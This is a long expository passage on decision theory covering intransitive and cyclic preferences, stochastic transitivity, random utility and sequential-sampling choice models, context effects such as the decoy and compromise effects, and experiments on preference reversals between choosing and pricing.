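Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Suppose a person ignores differences of up to 2/24. They choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e, each time for the extra 25 cents. Between a and e the difference is 4/24, so they choose e, completing the cycle. One subject described choosing in much this way, but when Tversky asked, the subject didn't think it might lead to intransitive choices.

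A lexicographic semiorder can cycle whenever several differences below the threshold on one attribute add up to a difference above it, and a later attribute favours the opposite order. Without a threshold, it works like alphabetical order and never cycles.

The *priority heuristic*, which the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006, fixes the order and the thresholds for everyone. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, gives the steps for gambles with two possible payoffs, neither of them a loss:

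1. Compare the lowest payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff in either gamble, choose the gamble with the higher one. (The tenth is rounded to a number such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.)
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the higher payoffs. If they differ by at least 0.1, choose the gamble with the higher probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher top prize.

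In the running example, C beats both A and B at the first step because it guarantees £4, and B beats A at the second. This gives the order C, B, A, which was the most common in the experiment. Tversky's gambles all have a lowest payoff of zero, so the heuristic goes to the second step. A difference in probability of 2/24 is below the threshold of 0.1 and a difference of 3/24 is above it, so the heuristic gives the same cycle as before.

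Rules of this kind have stranger implications than cycles. Suppose someone compares the lowest payoffs first, and for that reason prefers a 10% chance of $98 and otherwise $20 to an 11% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They must then also prefer a 10% chance of $22 and otherwise $20 to a 99% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, because the lowest payoffs haven't changed. Birnbaum found that people systematically violated this implication, and that very few showed the cycle the priority heuristic predicts.

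Comparing attributes separately can also lead a person to choose a dominated gamble, even when the rule has no thresholds. In one of Birnbaum's examples, the first gamble pays $100 with probability 0.8, $10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second pays $100 with probability 0.7, $90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The first dominates because its chance of reaching any given sum is at least as high. But a rule that takes the payoffs in order and adds up the differences in dollars and percentage points favours the second by 70, because the second loses 10 points on the chance of $100 and gains 80 from comparing $90 with $10.

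### Larger menus and the case for cycles

A two-place function doesn't determine a choice among three options when each loses to another. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended the theory to choices among more than two options. They showed that, under this extension, someone with cyclic pairwise preferences doesn't cycle through the options forever and can't be money-pumped into bankruptcy. In Sugden's later version, the preference between two options depends on what else is available.

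A simple rule of this type would score each gamble by adding its totals against the other two. A then scores −1.389 + 8.546, or about 7.16, while B scores 0.74 and C scores −7.90. With all three on offer, the person takes A and has no reason to trade it. They still violate contraction consistency, because they would take B if C were removed. Avoiding bankruptcy is also a weaker guarantee than never paying for something one could have kept for free, and the upfront pump requires only that the person make such a payment.

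Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, likewise turned Tversky's rule into a model of choice from whole menus. When all five of his gambles are on the menu, the first criterion removes a and b because their chances of winning are too far below e's. The second criterion then selects c, which has the highest prize of those left, although the rule would choose b over c if only those two were offered.

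Fishburn denies that cycles need any such repair. He thinks reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings, and that theorists are attached to transitivity partly because they want order. As with the common-ratio choices, describing the outcomes in more detail may remove the cycle for someone who finds regret painful. Fishburn's defence is therefore needed mainly for people who care how a payoff compares with the alternative even when the comparison doesn't distress them.

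Tversky defended the procedure, but not the preferences it produced. He considered transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that breaking it in this way was necessarily irrational. Evaluating complicated options takes effort and people make mistakes, so quickly comparing attributes may bring them closer to what they want than trying to give each option an overall score. People who use such a shortcut assume that nobody has arranged the options to exploit it, but Tversky had arranged them that way in his experiments.

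## Random choice and the influence of other options

Regret theory and the attribute rules can lead a person to choose in a circle, but they predict the same circle every time, whereas real people sometimes change their choices when asked again. In an experiment published by John Hey in 2001, 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in five separate sessions and were paid according to what they chose. On average they changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two. Only one person made identical choices in the last three sessions. Some of these changes may reflect indifference, which Hey gave people no way to express. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) puts the usual rate of changed choices at about 25% when two gambles have similar expected values but differ in risk.

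Many models therefore predict how often a person will choose each option. Let p(A, B) be the probability that someone offered A and B takes A. It can also stand for the share of a population that prefers A to B.

### Consistency conditions for probabilities

Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. Theorists have proposed three answers to how often the person should choose A over C:

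- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires at least 50%.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires more than 60%, the smaller of the two figures. (If the two figures are equal, the third may equal them.)
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 80%, the larger of the two.

Each condition applies only when both of the starting figures are at least 50%.

*Regularity* means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that a person chooses any particular option already on it. For someone who always makes the same choice from the same menu, regularity is the same as contraction consistency.

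Strong stochastic transitivity fails in an example from Leonard Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't decide when the shopkeeper adds a bell to the bicycle. Yet the child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require the child to always take the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969, when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked the slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when its shape was different, even though the difference in area was the same.

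He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, describe such choices with the formula

p(A, B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)),

where F is increasing and equals 1/2 at zero. The distance d measures how different the options are, and a direct route between two options is never longer than a route through a third. A bell adds little utility, but the two bicycles are so close together that the ratio is large. The pony is far from both, so the ratio stays near zero. He and Natenzon prove that choices fit this formula exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity.

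Some choices violate even the moderate condition. Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared a 29% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $17.50 and a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred the first to the second 59% of the time and the second to the third 72% of the time, but the first to the third only 51% of the time. These figures are converted from ratings of how strongly people preferred each gamble. Rieskamp and colleagues report that violations of weak stochastic transitivity are much rarer.

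### Luce's rule and the two buses

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed giving each option a fixed positive weight v. The probability of choosing A is then

v(A) / (the sum of the weights of everything on the menu).

If gambles A, B and C have weights 1, 2 and 3, a person offered B and C takes C 60% of the time. With all three on offer, the person takes C 50% of the time, B 33% and A 17%. The odds of C against B are 3 to 2 in both cases, because the ratio of their weights doesn't depend on the other options.

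Luce's rule satisfies strong stochastic transitivity because the weights are fixed, and it satisfies regularity because a new option can only increase the sum of the weights. Writing v(A) as e raised to the power u(A) gives the *logit* rule, which AI developers also use to train models on people's comparisons.

Even with fixed weights, a person can choose in a cycle by chance. If the person chooses once from each pair of gambles, the probability of A over B, B over C and C over A is 1/3 × 2/5 × 3/4, or 10%. The opposite cycle also has a probability of 10%, and under Luce's rule the two probabilities are always equal. The rule therefore does not easily explain why 16 of the 18 cycles in the envelope experiment went the same way.

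The fixed odds lead to implausible predictions when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to go to work by car or by blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise the same. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the blue bus stay even, and the odds between the two buses are also even, so each option has a probability of 1/3. Adding the red bus therefore lowers the predicted probability of driving from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the new bus differs only in colour. A more sensible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

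### Choosing by a random ranking

*Random utility models* can make that prediction. They assume that the utility of each option varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person chooses the option whose utility is highest at the time. This amounts to drawing a ranking at random and choosing the highest-ranked option on the menu. The traveller might rank the car first half the time and rank both buses above it the other half, with each colour of bus equally likely to come first.

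The logit rule is a random utility model in which each option's utility includes an independent random error. The independence assumption fails in the example of the red and blue buses, because a traveller who feels like taking the blue bus today would presumably be just as happy with the red one. Newer versions allow the errors to be correlated, or people's tastes to differ.

All random utility models satisfy regularity, because choices that follow a single ranking are contraction-consistent. Every ranking that puts X first on a large menu also puts X first on any smaller menu that includes it, so X can't be more likely to be chosen from the large menu.

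They don't all satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose a person has three equally likely rankings:

| Ranking | Choice from x and y | Choice from y and z | Choice from z and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y | x |
| y, z, x | y | y | z |
| z, x, y | x | z | z |

The person picks x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. Each individual choice follows a transitive ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle.

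If the person draws a new ranking for each question, the probability of making all three majority choices is 8/27, or about 30%, while the probability of the opposite cycle is only 1/27. If the person keeps one ranking for all three questions, they never cycle. Cycles that run mostly in one direction therefore don't show that anybody's preferences are cyclic. But no ranking can agree with all three majority choices, so the probabilities of those choices can't add up to more than 2. Some experimenters use this limit to test for cycles, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain.

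### How the choice might come about

Random utility models don't describe the steps a person goes through. Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, from 1972, does. Each option has a set of desirable aspects, such as convenience or low pollution, and each aspect has a weight. The person then does the following:

1. Pick an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Cross off every option that lacks it.
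3. Repeat with the remaining options until only one is left.

If the traveller gives equal weight to convenience, which only the car has, and low pollution, which both buses have, the traveller chooses the car half the time. The other half of the time, both buses remain as options and the traveller chooses each equally often.

With two options, shared aspects don't affect the choice, because picking a shared aspect eliminates neither option. The probability of choosing A over B is the weight of the aspects only A has, divided by the total weight of the aspects that only one of them has. Suppose a bicycle and a pony each have aspects worth 10 that the other lacks, and a bell is worth 1. The person always chooses the bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but chooses it over the pony only 11 times in 21. These probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity but satisfy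 the moderate condition. Regularity also holds, because the person could draw the whole order of aspects in advance, and each order ranks the options much as alphabetical order ranks words.

The *drift-diffusion model* explains both the choice and how long it takes. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 for memory tests, and researchers later applied it to preferences. A running total starts at zero, halfway between a threshold for A and a threshold for B. At each moment it moves by an amount proportional to u(A) − u(B), plus random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. If the thresholds are at +a and −a, the average movement per second is m and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

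p(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2am)).

With a = 1 and m = 0.5, the person chooses A 73% of the time. Doubling the distance to the thresholds raises this to 88%, but the average decision takes about 3.3 times as long. A smaller difference in utility makes choices slower and less predictable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe both effects as well established. If only m varies between pairs, the formula is a logit rule, so strong stochastic transitivity holds.

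*Decision field theory*, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, also uses running totals. In its later version for larger menus, each option has its own total, and the person's attention jumps at random between attributes. At each moment, the total for option A becomes

P(A) = s × (A's last total) + (A's value on the current attribute) − (the sum over the other options of c × their last totals).

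Here s is how much the person remembers, and c is larger for more similar options. The person chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold.

In decision field theory, the probability of choosing one of two options depends on the average difference in their utility divided by how much that difference varies. In an experiment by Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid nothing on average. When the sure amount was a loss of 1 cent, they took a gamble with a standard deviation of 5 cents 75% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 50 cents 56% of the time. When it was a gain of 1 cent, they took the safer gamble only 30% of the time and the riskier one 50%. No fixed scores fit these choices, because the safer gamble would have to score higher than the riskier one when the sure amount was a loss and lower when it was a gain. Decision field theory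 can fit them because a 1-cent difference in average payoff affects choice strongly when the standard deviation is 5 cents but very little when it is 50.

The models meet different conditions:

| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random utility in general | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | Not always | Yes |
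| Drift-diffusion, fixed thresholds and noise | Yes | Yes | Two options only |
| Decision field theory | Yes | Not always | Not always |

### Similarity, compromise and attraction

In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher separates random inconsistency, which comes from fluctuating values, from structured inconsistency, which usually comes from the context of a choice. In his example, a person chooses a 50% chance of $10 over a sure $3, but chooses the sure $3 when a 50% chance of $3 is also available.

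In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, as the red bus does. Similarity can also affect choices between two options. In 1971 David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in 46% of the possible triples. Random utility models can explain both results if the utilities of similar options rise and fall together.

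The *compromise effect* is the tendency to choose the middle option. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, gave 372 students choices between products that differed on two attributes. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair received 48% of choices when it was between a simpler, more reliable model and a fancier, less reliable one. It received only 26% when both alternatives were fancier and less reliable. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise.

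Products that nobody could choose had the same effect. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% risk. They chose the 12-hour battery 66% of the time when they also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, but 40% of the time when they saw an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. The available options were the same both times, so a random utility model with fixed probabilities can't explain the change.

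The *attraction effect* violates regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. In one beer problem, one six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality score of 50, while another cost $2.60 and scored 70. The researchers could add a decoy that cost $1.80 and scored 40. The first beer (the target) dominates the decoy, but the second (the competitor) doesn't, because it costs more.

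Almost nobody chose the decoys, yet the target's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 points on average. One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. Under a random utility model, its share on the larger menu could be at most 44%, however the utilities vary or correlate. The study compared different groups of students, but if every student satisfied regularity, the averages of comparable groups would too. The effect was much smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was then 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues suspected that many had repeated their earlier answers.

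The decoy may change the utilities themselves, for example by showing shoppers which prices are normal. A random utility model could explain the decoy's effect this way, but it would need a theory of how menus change utilities. Without one, the model would fit any pattern of choices.

Decision field theory offers a mechanism for the decoy effect. The decoy repeatedly compares badly with the target, so its total falls below zero. Subtracting this negative total from the other options' totals raises them, and raises the target's most because the target is the most similar to the decoy. The theory predicts a stronger effect when people deliberate for longer, which several experiments have found.

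Two recent models use simpler mechanisms. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), people combine an option's ranks on different attributes. For example, if the target is first on price and second on quality, and the competitor is the reverse, they tie. A decoy between them on price breaks the tie by pushing the competitor down to third on price without changing the target's ranks. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), noticing the decoy makes a person consider the target as well, so the target has more chances to be noticed. The decoy has this effect even when it is visible but unavailable.

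Simonson thought people choose the target because it is easy to justify. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected to defend their choices in class. But researchers have reported the effect in honeybees and slime moulds, so the need to justify a choice can't be the only cause.

### How reliable the attraction effect is

In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues reported that the effect disappeared when they replaced numbers with pictures, for instance with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Other researchers found no effect in choices between films with familiar titles. In some experiments the decoy made people more likely to choose the competitor, which is called a *repulsion effect*.

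Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested whether the display was responsible. Journal reviewers had accepted the design before the data came in. Of 2,293 participants, 1,996 chose from three-option menus for six consumer products, in 24 display formats. In all 24, participants chose the target more often than the competitor, about 1.5 times as often on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 23. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy.

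These comparisons were between options on the same menu, so they don't directly test regularity, but they still count against random utility. If people always rank a decoy below the option that dominates it, removing the decoy can't change which of the other two they choose. Since each product served equally often as target and competitor, people should then have chosen targets and competitors equally often.

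Evidence from perception is less favourable to the decoy effect. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, gave 50 people 400 trials of a visual task in which an earlier study had found the effect in rhesus macaques. They had predicted that people would show it too, but found no reliable effect.

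## Preference reversals between choosing and pricing

People can rank the same options differently depending on the question they are asked. Suppose someone chooses gamble B, a 60% chance of £8, over gamble A, a 30% chance of £18. When an experimenter asks for the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, they say £5 for A and £3.50 for B. This is a *preference reversal*, in which a person puts a higher price on the gamble they rejected.

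Psychologists call a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize a *P-bet* (P for probability) and one with a small chance of a large prize a *$-bet*. In the usual experiment, people choose between a P-bet and a $-bet with about the same expected value, and also price each bet separately. In most reversals, as in the example, the person chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher. Researchers call these *standard* reversals.

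### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce preference reversals. They had noticed in earlier work that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they set depended mostly on the amounts of money. In one pair, the P-bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $-bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

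They ran three experiments:

| People | Price requested | Stakes | P-bet choices reversed | $-bet choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real, paying $0.80 to $8 | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they chose a P-bet. Their selling prices for $-bets averaged $3.56 more than the expected value. Buying prices were much lower, which helps to explain why the second experiment produced fewer standard reversals.

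The 14 students who played for real money saw every pair three times, and the experimenter encouraged them to reconsider. One of them chose an almost certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, he priced the bet he chose at 400 points each time, and the one he rejected at 500, 650 and 550. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average.

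The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that the psychologists' findings applied to economics. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports the experiments they designed to discredit that work. They gave six pairs of bets, with expected values of $1.35 to $3.86, to two groups of about 45 students. One group received a flat $7, while the other played or sold bets for real, with one randomly selected answer determining the payment. Students in the flat-fee group reversed 56% of their P-bet choices, and those playing for real reversed 70%. Grether and Plott concluded that real incentives made the effect stronger.

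Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, shows that this conclusion depends on how one counts. Leaving out ties, the same data give these rates:

| Reversals as a share of | Flat fee: standard | Flat fee: opposite | Real stakes: standard | Real stakes: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the bet in question | 59% | 11% | 73% | 13% |
| All choices | 29% | 6% | 26% | 8% |
| Cases with the other bet priced higher | 39% | 22% | 32% | 46% |

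Students playing for real chose the P-bet less often (36% of the time instead of 49%), so standard reversals made up a larger share of P-bet choices even though there were slightly fewer of them. When reversals are measured as a share of cases with a given price order, the standard kind no longer has the higher rate, though it still outnumbers the opposite kind by about three to one in total.

In 1982 Werner Pommerehne and colleagues raised the stakes to an average of about 24 Swiss francs per person. People reversed 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Glenn Harrison objected in 1994 that people still had little reason to think carefully, because a reversal cost them only about 12 cents even if that answer counted. Braga replied that the true cost may be several times higher, since Harrison could calculate only a minimum.

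### Could people just be making mistakes?

Suppose people truly prefer the P-bet in a proportion p of cases, choose wrongly with probability r, and put the two prices in the wrong order with probability s. As a share of all cases, standard reversals then exceed the opposite kind by

(2p − 1)(s − r).

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected this explanation, but Braga points out that they tested it only with p set to 1/2, which makes the difference zero. Other values fit the data better. For example, the model fits Grether and Plott's real-stakes group if people truly prefer the P-bet in 12% of cases, choose wrongly in 32%, and order the prices wrongly in only 8%.

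People who chose wrongly 32% of the time would change about 43% of their choices when asked again, well above the usual 25% or so for gambles with similar expected values. The model comes close to the answers of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 students only if we assume their choices were little better than coin tosses, even though 65% of those students never rated a preference as merely "slight".

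### Paying people to state honest prices

Most experimenters who pay for prices use a mechanism that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964:

1. The person owns a gamble and states the lowest price they would accept for it.
2. A random device produces an offer.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the gamble for the amount of the offer. Otherwise they play it.

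Someone who values a gamble at £5 would miss an offer of £5.50 by asking for £6, and would sell for £4.50 by asking for £4. Asking for £5 avoids both mistakes. The stated price determines only whether the person sells, so they gain nothing by bargaining.

This reasoning relies on the independence axiom. Asking for £6 instead of £5 matters only if the offer falls between the two. A person whose preferences satisfy independence can ignore everything else that might happen, but someone who violates it may do better by stating a false price.

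For example, under cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 parameters, an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth the same as 2,270 for sure. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that the offer will be 2,700, and otherwise it will be zero. A seller who honestly asks for 2,270 has a 60% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,700. A seller who asks for 3,000 never sells, and so keeps the 80% chance of 4,000. Under the theory, asking for 2,270 has a value of 889 and asking for 3,000 has a value of 898. The person should therefore overstate the price, even though they would choose 2,700 over the gamble in a straight choice.

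Edi Karni and Zvi Safra published a general result of this kind in 1987. As Loomes and colleagues explain, it covers people whose preferences are transitive but violate independence, and who combine the probabilities of different stages correctly. The mechanism would lead any such person to price some pair of gambles in the wrong order. Karni and Safra gave an example that produces a standard reversal, but they did not give a general reason why reversals should mostly go that way.

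Charles Holt had made a related objection in 1986 to paying people for one randomly selected answer. Suppose a person prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but there is only a 1 in 4 chance that this question will count, and the other questions pay nothing. If the person considers the experiment as a whole, the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and many people prefer the second. They would then choose the 80% chance of 4,000 in the experiment, even though they prefer the certain 3,000 when offered the two options directly.

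Uzi Segal showed in 1988 that the mechanism can also fail if people don't multiply the probabilities together. They might instead replace the random offer with a single sum they consider equally good and compare that sum with the gamble.

If any of these arguments explains reversals, people's preferences may still be transitive. But reversals also occurred in two experiments that did not use the mechanism. James Cox and Seth Epstein had people price both bets in a pair, then let them play the one they had priced higher and bought the other from them for a flat fee. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used prices only to determine which bet a person would play.

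### A cycle or two ways of deciding

Regret theory explains a reversal as a preference cycle among the two bets and a sum of money. On this account, the prices are accurate but the preferences are inconsistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought instead that people use different procedures for choosing and pricing. To price a bet, people start with the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but they don't reduce it enough. A P-bet needs only a small reduction, so its price ends up about right, but a $-bet needs a large one and ends up overpriced. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Researchers call this explanation the *compatibility* hypothesis because the prize and the price are both sums of money.

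The results for the 49 pairs of bets in Lichtenstein and Slovic's buying-price experiment fit this account. When the $-bet's prize was larger relative to the P-bet's, more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no correlation with their choices. The difference between the two bets' possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with choices but no noticeable effect on prices.

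Under this explanation, people violate *procedure invariance*, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking about a preference give the same answer. They also violate it when no gambles are involved. In a 1988 study that Braga describes, people in Israel considered two road-safety programmes. One would reduce yearly deaths from about 600 to 500 for $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. Of those asked to choose, 67% took the more expensive programme. Other people saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% preferred the more expensive programme.

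One explanation is that people give more weight to the most important attribute, here the number of lives, when they choose than when they fill in a number. Psychologists call this the *prominence effect*.

### How much each cause contributes

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished preference cycles from mispricing by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash. They analysed standard reversals in which the cash fell between the person's prices for the two bets.

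The three gambles show how this works. Suppose someone chooses B over A, but prices A at £5 and B at £3.50. Gamble C, a certain £4, lies between these prices. Their choices between A and C and between B and C then show where the inconsistency comes from:

| A or C? | B or C? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A preference cycle | 10% |
| C | C | The $-bet is overpriced | 66% |
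| A | B | The P-bet is underpriced | 6% |
| C | B | Both are mispriced | 18% |

If a person prices option A at £5 but chooses £4 over it, the price overstates what A is worth to them. Overpricing of this kind occurred in 84% of the reversals, which supports the compatibility hypothesis and means that regret theory can explain only a small share.

The method can miss some cycles, though. Suppose the person would choose A over £3.70 and £3.70 over B, but would take £4 over either gamble. Their choices form a cycle through £3.70, but the test with £4 counts the reversal as overpricing. Random mistakes in the extra choices can also move a reversal from one row to another, so the percentages are not exact.

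### Decision times and newer experiments

Later experiments suggest that random error and overpricing together contribute to preference reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić, Kern and Wagner (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, timed 141 students as they chose between bets. They reasoned that random pricing errors are most likely to reverse the order of two bets when a person values them almost equally, and that these close choices take longer. Choices that formed part of a standard reversal were indeed slower than other choices of a P-bet.

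In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had people rank the bets instead of pricing them. Standard reversals became rare, but the choices involved in the remaining reversals were still slow. This suggests that noise produces reversals in both directions, and that overpricing of $-bets makes most of them go one way. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the ratings from 1971, when students who reversed rated their preferences as just as strong as other students did, although people may not notice that a choice is close.

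Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had people state probabilities instead of prices. They gave people a sum of cash and asked what chance of winning a larger prize they would accept in exchange. A random draw then set the chance on offer, just as the usual mechanism sets a price. People reversed their preferences less often under this method, and a model of random choice could account for the remaining reversals. But people whose answers contained more errors sometimes reversed less, so Collins and James warn that fewer reversals needn't mean more rational behaviour.

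Salience theory predicts that showing the other bet during pricing will also reduce reversals, because a $-bet's prize stands out less when another prize is in view than when a person compares it with having nothing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022), in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, tested this with 256 people online and 64 whose eye movements they tracked. Looking at the other bet slightly lowered people's prices for $-bets, but showing it had no detectable effect on the rate of reversals.

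Experience reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the gambles being played before they answered. Standard reversals became less frequent but were still more common than the opposite kind.

### Which condition a reversal breaks

The explanations blame different conditions:

| Explanation | Condition that fails |
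|---|---|
| Regret theory | Transitivity |
| Different procedures for choosing and pricing | Procedure invariance |
| Karni and Safra, or Holt | Independence |
| Segal | Combining the probabilities of successive stages |
| Random mistakes | None, as far as the underlying preferences are concerned |

A reversal implies a cycle only if we assume that a person who prices A at £5 would also be indifferent between A and £5 in a straight choice. This assumption fails if people choose and price by different procedures. Each option has a fixed price, so ranking options by price can't produce a cycle, and the person's choices may fit a single ranking too. The two rankings then disagree, but each can be transitive, and the person may have no single preference between A and B to which transitivity could apply.

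Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real and explained the inconsistency between their choices and their prices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their money. Two refused to change. One student said that choosing and pricing were "two different models" and that both were good enough for betting.

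A reversal alone therefore can't show that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Showing that requires an experiment with only choices, so Loomes and colleagues removed pricing from theirs in 1991.

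## Whether people really have cyclic preferences

To test for cycles using choices alone, Loomes and colleagues built ten sets of three gambles, or *triples*, for which regret theory allows a cycle in one direction but not the other. Each of the 200 people faced five triples. Of these people, 98 cycled at least once in the predicted direction and never in the opposite one, 19 cycled only in the opposite direction, 11 cycled both ways, and 72 never cycled.

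With gambles A, B and C, 16 of 100 people chose B over A, C over B, and A over C, while two chose the opposite cycle. In another triple, with the same prizes but half the chance of winning each, 14 of the same people chose the predicted cycle and three chose the opposite one. The predicted cycle was more common in all ten triples, and in seven of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

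The direction of the cycles matters more than their number. Over the ten triples, about 20% of people's answers formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but those cycles would be equally likely to go in either direction.

The experimenters also tried to prevent careless cycles. For most triples they printed all three choices on the same sheet, and they let people change their answers. The design deals with Holt's objection to random payment as well. A person who treats the whole experiment as one big lottery has no reason to prefer one cycle to the other, since both involve choosing A, B and C once each.

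### How mistakes can favour one direction

Random mistakes can produce one cycle more often than the other, although Loomes and colleagues expected them to produce both equally often. Suppose a person really prefers C to B and B to A, which was the most common order. A single mistake, choosing A over C, gives the predicted cycle. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes, choosing A over B and B over C. If the person gets the choice between A and C wrong 20% of the time and each of the other two wrong 10% of the time, they will show the predicted cycle 16% of the time and the opposite one less than 1% of the time.

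Choices among three gambles can form two different cycles, and any ranking of the gambles is one mistaken choice away from one cycle and two away from the other. Of the 82 people whose choices among A, B and C fitted a ranking, 63 were one mistake away from the cycle that regret theory predicts. Random mistakes alone would therefore produce more of the predicted cycles than of the opposite ones.

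In 1993 Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiment and couldn't reject a model in which people make random errors but nobody has cyclic preferences. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), point out that the model needed some error rates above 25%, and they find a theory unsatisfying if it lets people choose wrongly almost half the time. Starmer and Sugden ran the experiment again in 1998 and found the same lopsided cycles. The pattern is therefore reliable, but regular errors could also produce it.

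If regret causes the cycles, gambles tailored to each person's feelings about regret should produce more of them. In 2015, Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Alessandra Cillo measured regret theory's functions for each person, then built gambles that should make that person cycle if the theory were right. They found few cycles, and random error could explain those. This is a serious problem for regret theory, though people might still cycle for some other reason.

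### Asking the same question many times

An experimenter who asks each question only once can't distinguish a cyclic preference from a mistake. Tversky repeated his questions in the 1960s, using five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. He invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who looked likely to cycle. To qualify, a student had to prefer the larger prize in at least three of the four pairs of neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when choosing between the two extremes.

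Those eight students then chose 20 times from each pair over five weekly sessions. Six of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky expected. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

Because of the screening, six out of eight is weak evidence of how common such people are. Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. When he gave the preliminary test to 36 other students, 13 met the criterion with these gambles. Only six did when he doubled the gaps between the probabilities.

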